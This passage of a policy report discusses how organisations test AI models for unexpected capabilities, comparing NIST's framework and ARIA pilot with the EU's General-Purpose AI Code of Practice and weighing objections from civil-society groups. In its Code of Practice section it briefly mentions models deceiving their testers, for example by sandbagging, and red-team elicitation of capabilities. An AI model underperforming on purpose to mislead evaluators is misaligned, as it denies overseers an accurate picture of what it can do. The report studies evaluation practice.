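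The retest triggers correspond to ways earlier systems gained abilities after testing. For example, a rule that required new tests only for new models would have missed the improvement in GPT-4 Turbo's hacking that came from a new scaffold. The six-month limit covers changes outside the company, such as better prompting methods, that may not set off any of the other triggers.

The example leaves out the cost of the search and the chance that it fails. Three weeks is an arbitrary time limit, and four programmers may all overlook the same capabilities. The company could repeat the search with different people and another scientist model, then compare the two sets of discoveries to estimate how much both searches missed.

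### Open-ended testing in official programmes

NIST has tried part of this process in a pilot of ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a programme it launched in 2024. The pilot used three everyday scenarios: discussing television series without giving away the plot, planning meals, and providing travel information. Testers first checked whether an application did what its developer claimed. Red teamers then tried to make it misbehave, and ordinary users used it in a field test. The red teamers could look for problems that the organisers had not expected, and their findings could inform later tests.

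The pilot used deliberately harmless scenarios and concentrated on unwanted output. It therefore shows how to organise a process for turning unexpected findings into new tests, but provides little evidence about how well that process would catch a dangerous capability.

A newer NIST programme is closer to conventional benchmarking. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the AI Technology Evaluation, announced in July, will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Data that developers have not seen should make contamination less likely. But someone has to choose the areas first, so the programme will be more useful for measuring abilities in those areas than for finding new ones.

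The European Union's July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more explicit about searching. It is also voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to developers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. These developers identify systemic risks, much as an organisation does under Map, and then evaluate the model. The evaluation must include open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour, the boundaries of the model's capabilities and emergent properties.

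The Code thus puts the search for unexpected capabilities in what NIST would call Measure, and makes it a commitment, whereas NIST only suggests it. But the Code's purpose is narrower, because the testing is meant to improve understanding of a systemic risk. For example, a model's unexpected skill at forging handwriting might harm many people without counting as a systemic risk.

The difference is larger for elicitation. Developers who sign the Code agree to minimise both under-elicitation and the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging. They can adjust computing budgets, scaffolds and tools, or fine-tune the model. Their efforts should at least match those of the people likely to misuse the model, and their tests should match the conditions of its expected use. In NIST's Core, by contrast, "elicited" refers to finding out from people what a system should do (Map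 1.6). Measure 2.3 concerns conditions similar to real use, and the Playbook suggests regular tests in "non-optimized conditions".

NIST's approach is sensible for predicting how a product will perform in an office where no one has spent much time improving the prompt, but it would be a poor way to estimate what a determined attacker could achieve. An organisation that uses the framework for dangerous capabilities therefore has to add elicitation itself, perhaps with the help of AI 800-2, NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks.

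### Objections to focusing on capabilities

The American Civil Liberties Union has objected that talk of capabilities overstates what AI can do. A company might advertise a system that "identifies the best applicants" when its tests show only that the system imitates past hiring decisions. NIST shares some of this concern. It suggests documenting the assumptions behind any index of something that nobody can observe directly, such as "hireability" or "criminality". It also advises organisations to learn how to evaluate scientific claims about AI performance before they start designing a system.

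Careful wording removes much of the problem. A tester can check the claim that a system "matches this firm's past decisions for 80% of applicants", and a reader can see that the claim doesn't establish who the best applicants were. Open-ended testing can also expose a claimed ability that the system lacks. But tests can also understate what a system can do, as the original scores for GPT-4 Turbo's hacking and GPT-5.6 Sol's physics did. Discounting every impressive result would have led to the wrong conclusion in both cases.

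Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, has raised a different objection, that harm depends more on the setting than on the model. A crude program can do great damage if it wrongly cuts off people's disability benefits, while a powerful tool for finding software flaws may do none in a company that uses it only to repair its own code. Searching for spectacular skills also takes time away from looking for ordinary failures. NIST accepts much of the premise, writing that risks can arise from how a technology interacts with the way people use it, who operates it and the social context.

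The risk calculation includes both factors. The setting largely determines how often people attempt something and how much harm a success causes, while the model and its tools determine how often they succeed. If any of these three is zero, so is the calculated risk. The calculation leaves out harm from failures, such as the wrongly stopped benefits, so it can't be the entire risk assessment. For a narrow system with one well-understood use, the objection is largely right, and an organisation should spend most of its effort on the setting.

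It is less convincing for general-purpose models, because their developers don't know all the settings in which people will use them. Barrett and colleagues propose dividing the work by who has the information. The original developer would assess risks that arise early in development and rule out high-stakes misuses, while a company that builds a product on the model would establish the context for that product. They add that fine-tuned versions often have capabilities that the underlying model lacks, so a company building a product can't rely entirely on the original developer's list and has to repeat some of the search.

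### The framework's revision

In August 2026, NIST's website still offered version 1.0 of the framework, with a notice that a revision was in progress and an updated Playbook would follow. NIST explains that the White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. Some unofficial web pages have announced a "version 2.0", but these announcements are not reliable unless NIST's own site carries the document.

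None of the outcomes in the first table refers to the subjects that the White House wants removed, so that instruction alone would not require NIST to change them. The instruction may affect Map 1.2, which calls for demographic diversity as well as broad expertise in the team that establishes the context. Map 1.2 is somewhat relevant to discovery because people with different backgrounds and experience tend to try different things. NIST could also use the revision to move the search for unplanned capabilities from the Playbook into the Core, but it has not announced plans to do so.

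In the meantime, NIST has published additions to the framework, including a generative AI profile in July 2024 and a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile in April 2026. The revised framework may be hard to recognise by its title. In a bulletin of 9 November, NIST (2026) announced a draft report on attacks against machine-learning systems that uses "Super Intelligence (SI)" where earlier documents used "AI", though the bulletin doesn't mention the framework.
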